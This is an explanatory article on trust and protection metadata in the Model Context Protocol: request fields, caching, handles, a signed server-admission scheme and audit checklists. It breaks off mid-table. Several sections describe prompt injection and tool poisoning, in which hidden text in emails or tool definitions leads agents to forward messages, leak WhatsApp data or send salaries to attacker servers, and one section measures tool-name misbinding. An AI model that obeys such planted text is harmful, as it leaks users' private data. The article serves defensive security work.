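# How agents convey protection levels and trust assumptions to tools and servers

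## What passes between an agent and a tool server

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and other software does it. On its own, the model can only produce text. To look up a flight, change a file or pay an invoice, the agent sends a request to an outside program and passes the answer back to the model. Each request sends some of the user's data to that program, and each answer gives the model text that the user did not write. Whether this is safe depends on who is asking and with whose permission, how confidential the data is, and how the receiver must handle it. The protocols that agents use let the two sides state some of this information, but each side has to take the rest on trust.

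### The Model Context Protocol

The usual protocol for such requests is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. David Soria Parra pitched the idea to Justin Spahr-Summers in the summer of 2024, the two built it over the following months, and the AI company Anthropic released it on 25 November (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026, *Two Years of MCP Builders*). Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) says MCP was created because every new data source needed its own custom connection. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP security, calls this the M×N problem. Ten AI applications and fifty services need up to 500 connectors if each pair has its own, but only sixty pieces of software if each application and each service implements a common protocol.

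Anthropic handed MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in December 2025. MCP's development kits, the libraries for building clients and servers, had more than 700 million downloads in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from about 90 million in the same month a year earlier. Downloads are a loose measure of use because automated build systems fetch the same library repeatedly, but tool calls also grew. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), ChatGPT users' tool calls over MCP in August 2026 reached 98 times their January level.

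The Model Context Protocol (MCP) distinguishes hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application that runs the model and decides which tools the model may use, such as a chat program or a code editor. A server is a program that offers tools or data to the agent. The host contains a separate client for each server, which handles communication with that server. The official MCP overview uses the editor Visual Studio Code as its example. The editor creates one client when it connects to the server of Sentry, an error-monitoring service, and another when it connects to a server for the files on the user's own machine. A server may therefore run on the same machine as the host or on a remote one.

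The model produces text, and the host turns some of that text into requests, so the model never contacts a server itself. This gives the host most of the responsibility. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a page of the current specification, makes the host responsible for enforcing security policy, handling the user's consent and controlling anything that passes from one server to another. It also states that a server should receive only the information it needs, and should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers.

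### One tool call from start to finish

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification's page on tools, illustrates the exchange with a weather service. The client first sends a `tools/list` message, and the server replies with its tool definitions, which give each tool's name, description and input format. In this example, the tool is named `get_weather`, its description is that it gets current weather information for a location, and its input is one required piece of text, a city or zip code. The host merges the definitions from all connected servers into one list and places it in the model's context, all the text the model reads before it produces its next words.

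The user asks whether to take a coat in New York. The model has the list of tools, and instead of answering, it writes a short structured request that names `get_weather` and gives "New York" as the location. The host intercepts the request and can refuse it, ask the user for approval or let it through. If the host lets it through, the client sends the server a `tools/call` message with the tool's name and the location. Since the July 2026 version of MCP, every such message also carries the protocol version and the client's description of itself, because there is no longer an opening handshake to exchange them. The server replies that it is 72°F and partly cloudy. The host adds this reply to the conversation, and the model reads it and tells the user that they don't need a coat.

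Even this harmless exchange has two features that matter for security. Text from the server reaches the model twice, first in the tool definition, before any call, and again in the result. The model also writes the call's arguments after reading the whole conversation. The host keeps the full history, as the specification intends, but nothing in the message format stops the model from copying part of it into an argument that goes to the server.

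To reduce this risk, the specification recommends that clients "SHOULD" show the user a tool's inputs before sending them, and that a human "SHOULD" always be able to deny a call. In technical standards, SHOULD marks a recommendation rather than a requirement, which would be marked MUST. A host that automatically approves every call goes against the recommendation, but the messages it sends to the server look the same as those of a careful host.

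### Four properties, and what they rest on

Asking whether a connection is "secure" raises at least four questions, though people often treat it as one. Suppose an employee, Ana, has an agent that deals with her company's payroll server.

- Authentication establishes who is at the other end: the server checks that a request really comes from Ana's agent.
- Authorisation settles what that party may do: Ana's agent may fetch Ana's payslip and nobody else's.
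- Integrity means that nobody has altered a message on the way: the bank account number that arrives is the one Ana's agent sent.
- Confidentiality means that only the intended parties can read it: the office network carries the payslip without its operator learning the salary.

Encryption, authentication and authorisation do not guarantee one another. Encrypting a connection does not help if the server is an impostor. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes a failure of authorisation alone. Users of a server for the code-hosting site GitHub gave it blanket access to act on their behalf across private and public repositories. Malicious or compromised tools could then read private material and publish it in a public repository. Perfect authentication and strong encryption would not have prevented this, because the permission itself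 was too broad.

The NSA is severely critical of MCP as a whole. Many implementations omit authentication, authorisation is optional, and the protocol relies for integrity and confidentiality on encryption of the underlying connection, usually with TLS, which also protects web pages. MCP itself can neither enforce that encryption nor verify that it is present. The guidance dates from May 2026 and cites the November 2025 specification. The July release has since tightened several authorisation checks, so part of the criticism needs to be checked against the newer text. MCP's dependence on whoever builds and configures the software is harder to remove, and the NSA quotes an acknowledgement of this from the MCP documentation: "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level."

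A protection level states how the parties must protect a message or its data, for example against alteration, reading or onward disclosure. One such requirement is "Encrypt this so that only the payroll server can read it." Another is "Do not pass this salary to any other company," which is much harder to enforce because it concerns what the receiver does after the message has arrived.

A trust assumption is something one party must believe about another for a protection to work. Encrypting Ana's payslip request protects it only if the key belongs to the payroll server and the server does not copy the request into a log that much of the company can open. Cryptography can help check the first belief, but Ana's agent cannot observe what the server does with the request. Every protection level comes with trust assumptions, and problems tend to start when nobody has written them down. The NSA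 lists among the risks of MCP systems what it calls implicit trust relationships, in which one agent accepts another's output as valid without verifying it.

### Why the model is a weak point

An agent can follow an attacker's instructions even when all four properties hold. Suppose a mail server delivers Ana's messages to her agent. The server is genuine, the agent has permission to read the mailbox, and the messages arrive encrypted and unaltered. One of them, from a stranger, tells the reader to forward other messages to an outside address. A person would recognize this as an odd request from a stranger, but the model may act on it.

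The cause is that a language model receives the host's standing instructions, the user's question, the tool definitions and the tool results as one stream of text. Developers mark where each part came from and train models to give the marks weight, but models can still ignore them, though they usually don't. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with an older attack, SQL injection, in which somebody types a fragment of a database command into, say, the name field of a web form, and a careless program pastes it into the command that it sends to the database. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never reads the name as a command.

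No such separation exists inside a prompt. The model is "simply predicting the most likely next token from the text so far", according to an article quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*. A token is a word or part of one. David C writes that current models enforce no security boundary within a prompt.

In a prompt injection attack, the model follows text in the data it reads as if it were an instruction from the user. The data can be an email, a web page, a calendar entry or anything else that a tool returns, and even a trustworthy server can deliver it. Tool poisoning instead puts the misleading instructions in a tool definition, which the model reads when choosing tools. The attacker is usually the server's operator or somebody who has tampered with the server.

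A poisoned definition can do harm even if the model never calls the tool it describes, because the host has already placed the text in the model's context. It can also affect how the model uses other servers. MCP gives each server a separate client, but the definitions from all of them enter the same model's context. The NSA reports a demonstration in which tool descriptions from a malicious server led an agent to expose WhatsApp messages that it could access through a different, trusted server, even though the two connections remained separate.

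A protection that consists of an instruction to the model, such as "treat this file as confidential", therefore depends on the trust assumption that no other text in the context will lead the model to disregard it. That assumption is weak, which is why much of the work on agent security aims to move decisions out of the model and into the software around it.

### Hints, contracts and the routes they travel

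A March post by Model Context Protocol (2026) on tool annotations, a server's optional statements about a tool's behaviour, distinguishes hints from contracts: "Hints inform decisions; contracts enforce them." A server's declaration that a tool only reads data is a hint. A host might use it to skip a confirmation prompt, but a dishonest server can make the same declaration and delete files anyway. An operating system restriction that denies the tool's process write access to the disk is a contract, because it prevents the deletion whatever the server declares.

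According to the post, a statement that is useful only if it is true belongs somewhere that can enforce it, such as the authorisation layer, the network connection or the environment in which the tool runs. A promise that a tool cannot send data out therefore needs enforcement, whereas a display name can be a hint, because a false one would at worst look wrong on the screen.

In practice the two often work together, and then it takes some care to see which part is which. A company can program its host to block any tool that reaches the internet once a session has touched private data. The host enforces that rule without fail. But if it learns which tools reach the internet from the servers' own declarations, the rule is only as good as those declarations, and the trust assumption has moved to a less visible place. (A MUST in the specification is no contract in this sense either. It binds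 the people who write the software, and something else has to catch them if they ignore it.)

Statements about trust pass in three directions. In one, the agent sends the server the client's name, any credential the client holds and, if the protocol supports it, a protection level for the data in the request. The server has to decide how much of this it can verify, and a name the client chose for itself does not prove its identity.

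The server sends the agent tool definitions, annotations and results. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) describes a feature, opened for public testing in Claude applications, that also lets a server supply skills. Skills are packaged instructions that guide the model in carrying out a kind of task, so a host that accepts one is trusting the server to write instructions as well as data.

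The remaining statements come from a third party. In MCP this is most often an authorization server, which issues access tokens, credentials that let their holder use a server within stated limits. The tool server uses the token to determine what the client may do. Under the July 2026 rules, summarised in the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), an authorization server should identify itself in its reply, and the client must validate that identity before exchanging the reply for a token. Otherwise an attacker could exploit a client that confuses one authorization server with another. With this check, the agent and tool server no longer have to rely on each other's claims about permissions, but both depend on the issuer. If the issuer grants a token to the wrong client, the tool server cannot detect the mistake from the token.

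## Reading what a request tells the server

Suppose Ana asks her agent what she earned in November, and the payroll server offers a tool named `get_payslip`. The model picks the tool, the host lets the call through, and the client sends this request under the July 2026 version of MCP:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Name: get_payslip
Mcp-Method: tools/call
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
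Content-Type: application/json

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 41,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": { "elicitation": {} },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": { "name": "OfficeAssistant", "version": "3.2" },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28"
    },
    "name": "get_payslip",
    "arguments": { "month": "2026-11" }
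  }
}
```

The lines at the top are web (HTTP) headers. The part in braces is the body, written in JSON-RPC, a format programs use to call functions in other programs. The `id` lets the client match the server's answer to this request. The model supplied only the tool's name and the arguments, and the client's code wrote the rest. The request doesn't include Ana's name, so if the server has to identify whose payslip to fetch, it would have to use an access token, sent in another header.

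### Headers that repeat the body

Three of the headers repeat the version, the method and the tool's name from the body. *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the Model Context Protocol specification's page on sending messages over the web, explains that this lets gateways and load balancers route and inspect requests without parsing the body. Ana's company might run a gateway that lets every employee call `get_payslip` but lets only payroll staff call `change_bank_account`.

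If the gateway reads the header and the server acts on the body, a client could put a permitted name in the header and a forbidden one in the body. Any server that processes the body must therefore compare the two and reject a mismatch with HTTP status 400 and error code -32020. Earlier versions of MCP lack this rule, so a gateway that enforces policy on these headers should refuse requests that give an older version or none. The policy still depends on the server making the comparison, so the gateway's operator has to test that it does.

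A server can also add headers by marking an argument in a tool definition with `x-mcp-header`. The client must then copy that argument's value into a header. In the specification's example, a database tool's region setting becomes a header. The Model Context Protocol specification warns server developers not to mark passwords, keys or personal data this way, because intermediaries can read headers. The client has to reject a malformed mark, but no rule requires it to check whether a well-formed one exposes personal data such as an employee number.

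### What the client states about itself

The `_meta` object holds information about the message. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires the protocol version and the client's capabilities on every request, and a server must reject a request that lacks either, with error code -32602. The client's name and version are only recommended. (The short example in the Model Context Protocol release announcement includes the client's name and omits both required fields, so a server that follows the specification would refuse it.)

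Capabilities are the optional features the client supports. Ana's client declares `elicitation`, MCP's term for asking the user for input, so the server may send it questions for her. If a call needs a feature the client has not declared, the server must return error -32021 with a list of what is missing. A capability describes what the software can do and does not grant permission.

The specification describes the client's name as self-reported and unverified. It says the name is meant for display, logging and debugging, and recommends against using it to make security decisions or change the server's behavior. If a payroll server gave fuller answers to clients named "OfficeAssistant", any client could get those answers by using that name.

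### What comes back

The payroll server answers:

```json
{
  "id": 41,
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "result": {
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/serverInfo": { "name": "payroll", "version": "5.0" }
    },
    "content": [ { "type": "text", "text": "Net pay for November 2026: 2,940 euros" } ],
    "isError": false,
    "resultType": "complete"
  }
}
```

The server's name is no more trustworthy than the client's. A `resultType` of "complete" means the content is final, while "input_required" means the server needs more information first. The client must treat any unrecognized value as invalid.

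Two further fields, `ttlMs` and `cacheScope`, control caching, the reuse of stored answers. They are absent here because tool call results don't carry them. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) requires them on tool lists, a server's description of itself, and reads of resources, which are data the server offers at an address. `ttlMs` is how many milliseconds the client may treat the answer as fresh. `cacheScope` determines who may reuse it. If it is "public", any client or shared gateway may store the answer and serve it to any user. If it is "private", a cache may reuse the answer only for the same authorization context, so a different access token needs a different cache.

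Marking a response "public" by mistake can leak data even if the server checks every access token correctly. Suppose payslips are also available as resources, and every employee reads the same address, "my latest payslip". A cache recognizes a repeated request by its method and parameters, which are identical for Ana and her colleague Bruno. If the server marks Ana's response "public", the company's gateway may store it and return it to Bruno without contacting the server again. The official Python and TypeScript development kits default to a cache lifetime of zero milliseconds and "private", so developers using either kit have to set "public" deliberately.

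`cacheScope` governs stored copies of one answer. It is not a sensitivity label, despite the names "private" and "public". A host can fully respect "private" and still let the model pass the payslip to another server. "Public" means an answer contains no user-specific data, and a secret price list that is the same for every employee comes close to meeting that definition. The specification also forbids servers from relying on the field for access control, and Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, a page for users of the Python kit, states that "Honoring the hints is the client's choice".

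| Field | Who asserts it | Who verifies it | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol version (header and `_meta`) | Client | Server checks that the copies match and that it supports the version | Server rejects a mismatch; a client that breaks the rules of the version it names may misread answers |
| `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` headers | Client | Server compares them with the body | If the server skips the comparison, a gateway may admit a call that its policy forbids |
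| `clientCapabilities` | Client | Nobody | Server asks for input that the client cannot supply, or refuses a call that would have worked |
| `clientInfo` | Client | Nobody | Logs name the wrong program, and an impostor passes any rule based on the name |
| `arguments` | Model, through the client | Server can check format and permission, but not why the model chose them | Server acts on a request that the user never made |
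| `serverInfo` | Server | Nobody | Screens and logs name the wrong service |
| `resultType` | Server | Client checks only that it knows the value | The agent treats unfinished work as done, or the user answers a needless question |
| `ttlMs` | Server | Nobody | Client uses an outdated answer or fetches too often |
| `cacheScope` | Server | Nobody | A false "public" can give one user's data to another |

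Verification, where it exists, mostly checks one part of a message against another. This catches inconsistent messages, but a dishonest sender can easily pass the check by writing a consistent one.

### From sessions to handles

Until July 2026, a client opened a connection with an `initialize` message, and the two sides exchanged versions, capabilities and names. The server could reply with a session identifier that the client had to attach to every later request. This suited a single application connecting to a program on the same machine. Jaiswal (2026) explains in *MCP 2026-07-28* that it worked badly for large services because the session tied a client to the one machine that stored it, and a dropped connection could lose the session's state.

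The July version dropped the session identifier along with the handshake. Each request now includes the information needed to process it, so any machine running the server can handle it. A client can call `server/discover`, which every server must support, to learn the server's features in advance, or it can skip this and start with a tool call. The specification forbids servers from relying on earlier requests to identify the client, even on the same connection. A server that used to check permission once, at the start of a session, now has to check it on every call.

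Many tasks still need to keep state between calls. The server now does this with a handle, an identifier that one tool returns and later tools accept as an argument. In the specification's example, a shop's `create_basket` tool returns a `basket_id`, which the model then passes to `add_item`. According to both Jaiswal and the release announcement, this is better than hidden session state because the model can see the handle and carry it between tools.

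The same visibility creates a risk that neither discusses. The old session identifier travelled in a header outside the model's context, so injected text could not make the model reveal it. A handle is in the model's context, so the model can copy it into a call to a different server. The severity of this risk depends on what the handle can be used for without other credentials. For servers that authenticate their callers, Model Context Protocol's guidance is that "a handle is a name, not a capability", so the server should check on every call that the caller may use the basket. If a server has no authentication, anyone who obtains the handle can use it, so the guidance recommends a long random identifier with a limited lifetime.

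### When the server needs an answer from the user

Ana now asks the agent to change the bank account for her salary, and the payroll server wants her to confirm. Under earlier versions the server could send the client a request of its own over an open connection. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) replaces this with a retry, in four steps:

1. The client calls `change_bank_account`.
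2. The server returns "input_required" with its questions in a field named `inputRequests`. It can add `requestState`, a string that records where it had got to. This ends the first request.
3. The client gathers the answers.
4. The client sends the original call again under a new `id`, with the answers in `inputResponses` and an exact copy of `requestState`.

The server that receives the retry needs no memory of the first attempt because the client sends back the server's saved state in `requestState`. The client could have changed that string, so servers must treat it as if an attacker controlled it. If the string affects permissions or what the server does, the server must protect it cryptographically against alteration and reject any copy that fails the check. It should also tie the string to the user, the original request and a short expiry time. A client can still send a valid string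 twice, so a server that pays out money has to keep its own record of what it has already done.

A server that asks for confirmation has to trust the client's report that the user accepted. In the release announcement, Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase welcomes the new pattern because it lets Supabase's tools ask the user before running a query that would delete data. According to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, a guide to the TypeScript kit, the client by default answers such questions through functions that the host's developer has registered. Such a function may show Ana a dialog box or fill in "accept" itself, and the server can't tell which. A server can therefore use this pattern to catch honest mistakes, but not as proof that a person agreed.

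### What Roots and Sampling used to convey

Besides elicitation, servers can send clients two older kinds of request, both of which Model Context Protocol deprecated in July. Roots let a server request a list of the directories or files it should work on, but the specification called the list informational guidance and did not require servers to stay within it. Van Gent (2026), in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, cites this vagueness and low adoption as reasons to drop the feature. A tool argument or the server's configuration can name the directory instead. This is more explicit, but a dishonest server can ignore an argument as easily as a root, so the operating system still has to enforce the limit.

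Sampling let a server ask the host's model to write text for it, with the server supplying the prompt. Van Gent calls it the most security-sensitive of the features, because it opened a route for prompt injection and for getting data out. Servers that need a model should now call a model provider directly. This protects the host, but it also means that the server's prompts, with whatever user data they contain, go to a provider that the host neither chose nor sees. (Servers could always do this. Sampling at least gave them an alternative.)

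Roots and Sampling still work. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) allows their removal no earlier than the first version released on or after 28 July 2027, so a host may receive Roots and Sampling requests for some time. The host can avoid them by not declaring the capabilities, since a server must not request a kind of input the client has not declared.

### What the request cannot say

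Suppose Ana is applying for a mortgage, and her agent sends her salary to a broker's server as an ordinary argument, `"net_pay": 2940`. The core request has no field for the client to state that the figure is confidential or that the broker may use it only for this application. The broker can see from the argument's format that it is a number, and the tool's description may explain what the number is for, but the broker wrote that description.

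The request also contains nothing about why the model made the call. Ana may have asked for it, or a sentence hidden in an email may have led the model to send her salary to a stranger's server. The client would send the same fields and a valid access token in both cases. `_meta` can carry identifiers that link related requests for debugging, but they don't record whose words prompted the call.

Results can carry slightly more information than requests. A server can label content with its intended audience (the user or the model), a priority and a modification date, but none of these labels marks it as confidential. Developers can add their own keys to `_meta`, and there are proposals for standard sensitivity fields, but a server need not act on such a key without prior agreement.

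The host and the server fill these gaps with assumptions about each other, which Syed (2026) describes in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*. The host trusts the server to keep a tool's effects within their proper scope, and the server trusts that the arguments come from an authorised host that has vetted its inputs. Syed writes that both assumptions often fail in practice. File tools, for example, frequently reach directories their stated purpose does not require. Injected text can also steer the model that produces the arguments, so Syed wants servers to treat every argument as untrusted, even when they have authenticated the host.

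That conclusion follows from how agents work and does not depend on the authority of Syed's document, which is modest. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and this version expired on 3 December 2026. Syed's evidence is a set of public bug reports about particular servers and a scanner that Syed tested only on purpose-built examples. Syed also overstates the case by claiming that MCP has no binding security requirements. The July specification requires servers to validate all tool inputs and implement access controls, for instance.

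One of the draft's rules is out of date. Syed found that some servers listed their tools before the `initialize` handshake finished and so skipped access checks, and proposes requiring servers to refuse tool calls until the handshake is complete. The July version no longer has this handshake, so a server that applied the rule there would refuse every call. Current servers should instead check access as part of handling each request.

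The fields have not changed since July. In late November 2026, the Model Context Protocol's list of changes for the next version had two entries. One updates the reference for the documents in which clients publish details about themselves. The other restores an optional `_meta` field that the July version accidentally dropped from several requests and responses between server and client.

### Checking a logged request

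A log of the raw messages can settle many of these points. The TypeScript kit removes `resultType` and separates out the reserved `_meta` fields before the developer's code receives a message, so a log written by that code may lack them. The tests below that send altered requests should be run on one's own server, with test accounts.

1. Establish which version the two sides are using. An `initialize` message or an `Mcp-Session-Id` header indicates the older protocol. The TypeScript kit still uses it unless the developer opts in to the new one, even in its current major version. A single request with the new `_meta` fields does not settle the matter, because a client can send one to probe an old server and then fall back.
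2. Compare the version, method and tool name in the headers with those in the body. Then send a request in which they differ and confirm that the server answers with status 400 and code -32020. A request without `clientCapabilities` should produce -32602.
3. Look for any header that starts with `Mcp-Param-`. It contains a copy of an argument, and every intermediary that handles the unencrypted request can read it.
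4. Search the server's code and the gateway's rules for decisions that depend on `clientInfo`, and the host's for decisions that depend on `serverInfo`. A permission that changes when the name changes is a fault.
5. Read the arguments and ask whether the tool needs each of them. A weather tool that receives a paragraph of conversation has received too much, whatever the reason.
6. Take a handle that the server issued to one test user and use it with another's access token. The server should refuse. It should also refuse a `requestState` that someone has altered or moved to another user's request, if the string affects permissions or actions.
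7. For every list or resource marked "public", fetch it as two users with different permissions. If the answers differ, the mark is wrong.
8. For a call that changed or disclosed something important, find the matching entry in the host's own log: what the user had asked, what the model had read since then, and whether a person approved the call. The server's log can't supply this, since the request never contained it.

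## Deciding which servers the agent may use

When Ana's agent connects to the payroll server over TLS, the server presents a certificate. A certificate authority, an organisation that browsers and operating systems trust, has confirmed that the holder of the certificate's key controls the address `payroll.example`. The server then proves that it holds the key. These checks establish that the agent has reached the address it asked for and that nobody in between can read or alter the traffic.

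The certificate doesn't show that Ana's company wants its agents to use this server, or that the server is allowed to receive salary data. Anyone can register a domain and get a valid certificate for it, including an attacker who picks a name close to the payroll provider's. If a hidden sentence in an email leads the model to request a connection to the attacker's server, TLS will keep others from reading Ana's data in transit, but the attacker will still receive it.

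An access token doesn't help the host decide whether to use a server either, because the server uses the token to check what Ana may do. Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, points out that MCP has no step for the host to make this decision, so connecting to a server usually means accepting every tool it offers.

Metere's company, Enclawed, makes a security-hardened gateway for AI agents. It wanted its agent to use Google's servers for Gmail, Calendar and Drive without giving the model every tool on them. Its system makes the host check each server and each tool, without changing MCP's messages. Enclawed ships the system in its products, so the description and the tests below come from the vendor.

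### A signed statement of clearance

The server publishes a small document at a fixed path on its own address, `/.well-known/enclawed-clearance.json`. The payroll server's might read:

```json
{
  "v": 1,
  "id": "example.payroll",
  "publisher": "example-payroll-ltd",
  "version": "5.0",
  "clearance": "confidential",
  "capabilities": ["mcp-server"],
  "netAllowedHosts": ["payroll.example"],
  "signerKeyId": "example-payroll-2026",
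  "signature": "(signature in base64)"
}
```

The `clearance` field gives the highest sensitivity of data the server is approved to receive. The entry "mcp-server" prevents anyone from passing off a document signed for another purpose, such as a software extension, which Enclawed signs in the same format. The signer creates the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The signature covers all the other fields shown, so raising the clearance after signing invalidates it. The signer and the host both put the fields in a standard order first, because the check would fail if the order differed.

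The host accepts signatures only from keys in its trust root. Each entry holds a public key and a list of the levels the key can be used to approve. Ana's company might accept its own security department's key up to RESTRICTED and a supplier's key only up to INTERNAL. If the supplier claims RESTRICTED in a document it signs, the host refuses the document even though the signature is genuine. Enclawed's development bundle comes with three keys, two limited to INTERNAL and one approved up to RESTRICTED-PLUS. Operators are meant to replace them with their own keys before real use.

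In Enclawed's stricter edition, the host locks the trust root at startup, so nothing can add a key while the host runs, but the lock also makes it harder to remove one. The clearance document has no expiry date, and there is no channel for revoking a key early; Metere lists both as future work. If somebody stole a signing key, the operator would have to restart the hosts with a new trust root or wait for the key to expire, if it has an expiry date.

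The signature shows who vouched for the server but not how carefully they checked it, so the company is trusting the signer's judgement as well as trusting the signer to keep the key safe.

### The checks, in order

The host runs these checks before it admits a server, and runs the clearance check again when it sends a tool call. It stops at the first failure.

1. The host can fetch and read the document, and `capabilities` includes "mcp-server".
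2. The document names a signing key and contains a signature.
3. The key is in the trust root.
4. The key has not expired.
5. The trust root lets that key vouch for the claimed level.
6. The signature matches the document.
7. The claimed level is at least the level that the host requires.
8. If the document lists permitted hosts, the server's address is among them.

The order of the checks changes which reason the host records for a refusal and how much work the host spends on a bad document. Metere calls the order relevant to security, but it can't change whether the host admits a server, because a server has to pass every check.

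The last check stops an attacker from using a copy of the payroll server's genuine document at another address. But the list of hosts is optional, and a document without one is valid at any address, so a signer should always include it.

After a failure, the stricter edition refuses the connection. The open edition returns a warning and lets the host continue, so its protection depends on how the host responds to warnings.

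### Comparing levels

The comparison in the seventh check is

rank(server) ≥ rank(required)

where each level has a number. In Enclawed's default ladder PUBLIC is 0, INTERNAL is 1, CONFIDENTIAL is 2, RESTRICTED is 3, RESTRICTED-PLUS is 4 and SCI (for "sensitive compartmented information") is 5. Suppose Ana's company requires CONFIDENTIAL for payslips. A server cleared only for INTERNAL fails, because 1 is less than 2. A server cleared for CONFIDENTIAL passes, and it would also pass for the staff phone list, which requires INTERNAL, because 2 is greater than 1.

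Enclawed also supplies ladders for US government, healthcare and financial data, and an operator can define another. The document names a level but has no field for the ladder that level comes from, so the host looks the name up in its own ladder. If the publisher's CONFIDENTIAL is one step above public and the host's is one step below top secret, the check passes even though the two levels differ. Some ladders also define compartments, such as mental health records, but the comparison rule uses only the rank.

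A more serious limit is that the operator sets the required level in advance, in the host's entry for the server, so it doesn't depend on what a particular call contains. If the model copies a paragraph from a RESTRICTED contract into a request to a calendar server registered at INTERNAL, the host compares the same two numbers as it would for a harmless request and lets the call through. To stop that, the host would need to know how sensitive the data in the call is.

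### A closed list of tools

Each tool needs permission separately from its server. The host keeps a registry with one entry per server, which records the address, the required protection level and a closed list of permitted tools. The host sends a call only if the tool's name exactly matches one on the list, regardless of which tools the server advertises or the model selects. It refuses to call any server that has no entry.

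Metere's main example is Gmail, but Google publishes no clearance document for its server. Enclawed therefore ships its gateway with a bridge, a signed software extension that registers Google's address at the INTERNAL level with a list of tools for reading and composing mail, such as `list_labels`, `search_threads` and `create_draft`. The host then skips the search for a clearance document and admits the server based on the bridge's signature. If injected text makes the model try to call `delete_everything`, which is not on the list, the host blocks the call before anything reaches the network.

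This is a sensible way to use a server whose operator takes no part in the scheme, but the user has to rely on Enclawed's claim that Google's server may receive INTERNAL data, because Google hasn't made that claim itself. The bridge's signature also doesn't show that its code is harmless. Public servers don't publish these documents yet, so most admissions today would have to work this way, and the closed list of tools would then provide more protection than the clearance check.

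The list controls which tools the model can call, but not which tool definitions it reads. In Metere's design, the model still chooses from the server's full tool list. Since a poisoned definition can influence the model even if the tool is never called, a careful host also removes the definitions of forbidden tools before the model sees them.

The host logs each admission, warning and refusal. The log is hash-chained, so each entry includes a short fingerprint of the one before it. Changing or deleting an entry in the middle breaks the chain. Somebody who controls the whole log could still rebuild the chain or cut off its end, unless someone keeps a copy of the latest fingerprint elsewhere. Enclawed offers optional outside witnesses for the log.

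### Enclawed's tests

The admission system and its Google bridge passed all 48 tests, 20 of which were adversarial. The tests ran against simulated servers, with a counter to detect any request sent despite a refusal. For the tool list, a language model wrote 31 tool names with disguises such as extra spaces, look-alike letters or a second command attached. The host refused all of them, and the counter stayed at zero. For the clearance check, the testers used two valid documents and twelve that each had a single flaw. The host admitted the valid ones and refused each of the others for the expected reason.

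A larger run used the small open model Llama 3.2 as the attacker, with 1,500 rounds for tool names and 1,500 for documents. The model produced 27,025 different tool names and 14,378 different forged documents, and the host refused them all. In a separate trial against Google's real Gmail server, the host sent a permitted call and blocked a forbidden one.

The large numbers of tests add less evidence than they seem to, because the host accepts only exact name matches and a model without a signing key can't produce a valid signature. Metere acknowledges that the result doesn't depend on how good the attacking model is. Such tests can find programming mistakes, and they showed that an earlier version of the host accepted a valid document that had been copied to a different server.

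None of this measures how often an operator puts a dangerous tool on the list, or what a hijacked model can do with permitted tools. Metere explicitly excludes servers that misbehave within their permitted tools and the content that crosses an admitted connection. In the Gmail example, a hijacked model could search the mailbox for anything, write what it found into a draft, and pass every check. Admission also doesn't detect later changes to tool definitions.

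### Not yet part of MCP

Metere submitted the design to MCP as SEP-2809. MCP's *Security Charter*, dated 13 June 2026, lists it as a draft. Under MCP's rules, a working group must agree to sponsor a draft before it can be marked ready for review. SEP-2809 is not among the accepted or final proposals in MCP's published index, which runs to October 2026. For now, only hosts that have adopted Enclawed's format can interpret a server's clearance document.

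A standard would let a server publish a single document for all hosts instead of one per vendor, and hosts that don't support it would never fetch the document. The proposal isn't quite complete enough to adopt as it stands, though Metere argues that it is. Its rules require hosts to ignore unknown fields, while its formal schema forbids those fields, so two hosts could both follow the proposal and yet one could accept a document that the other rejects. The proposal also lets a server send the document in its reply to `initialize`, the handshake that MCP dropped a month later.

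MCP has a final standard for Server Cards, but they serve another purpose. Model Context Protocol's *Server Card Charter* says the group behind them works on how clients discover and use servers. Also, a server that runs as a program on the user's machine has no web address where it could publish anything. The host has to verify the program file instead, and the Security Charter lists as an open question where the rules for that belong.

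### When a familiar tool name leads to the wrong server

When several servers are connected, the model still has to choose among their tools, using their names, descriptions and input formats. MCP requires a tool's name to be unique only within its server, so an expenses server could offer its own `get_payslip`, and the model couldn't tell from the name which one Ana means.

In *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026) call the resulting error tool-provider misbinding and measure how often it happens. They connected a client to a legitimate server, whose tool `data_fetch_and_store` fetches and stores a dataset, and to an attacker's server with one tool. The attacker controlled only its own server. Its tool had either the same name as the legitimate tool or an unrelated one. The description was unrelated, copied from the legitimate tool, or rewritten to sound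 official, with phrases such as "enterprise-approved". The input format either accepted the arguments that the task needed or didn't. They tested each of five models 50 times on each of the twelve combinations, using ten wordings of the request five times each, for 3,000 trials in all.

The table shows the percentage of trials in which the model chose the attacker's tool. Brackets show the percentage in which it asked the user to clarify, where that was above zero.

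| Attacker's tool | Claude Sonnet 5 | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.7 Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same name, unrelated description, unusable inputs | 0 (2) | 0 | 0 (20) | 2 | 0 |
| Same name, copied description, unusable inputs | 0 (22) | 0 | 0 (46) | 0 | 0 |
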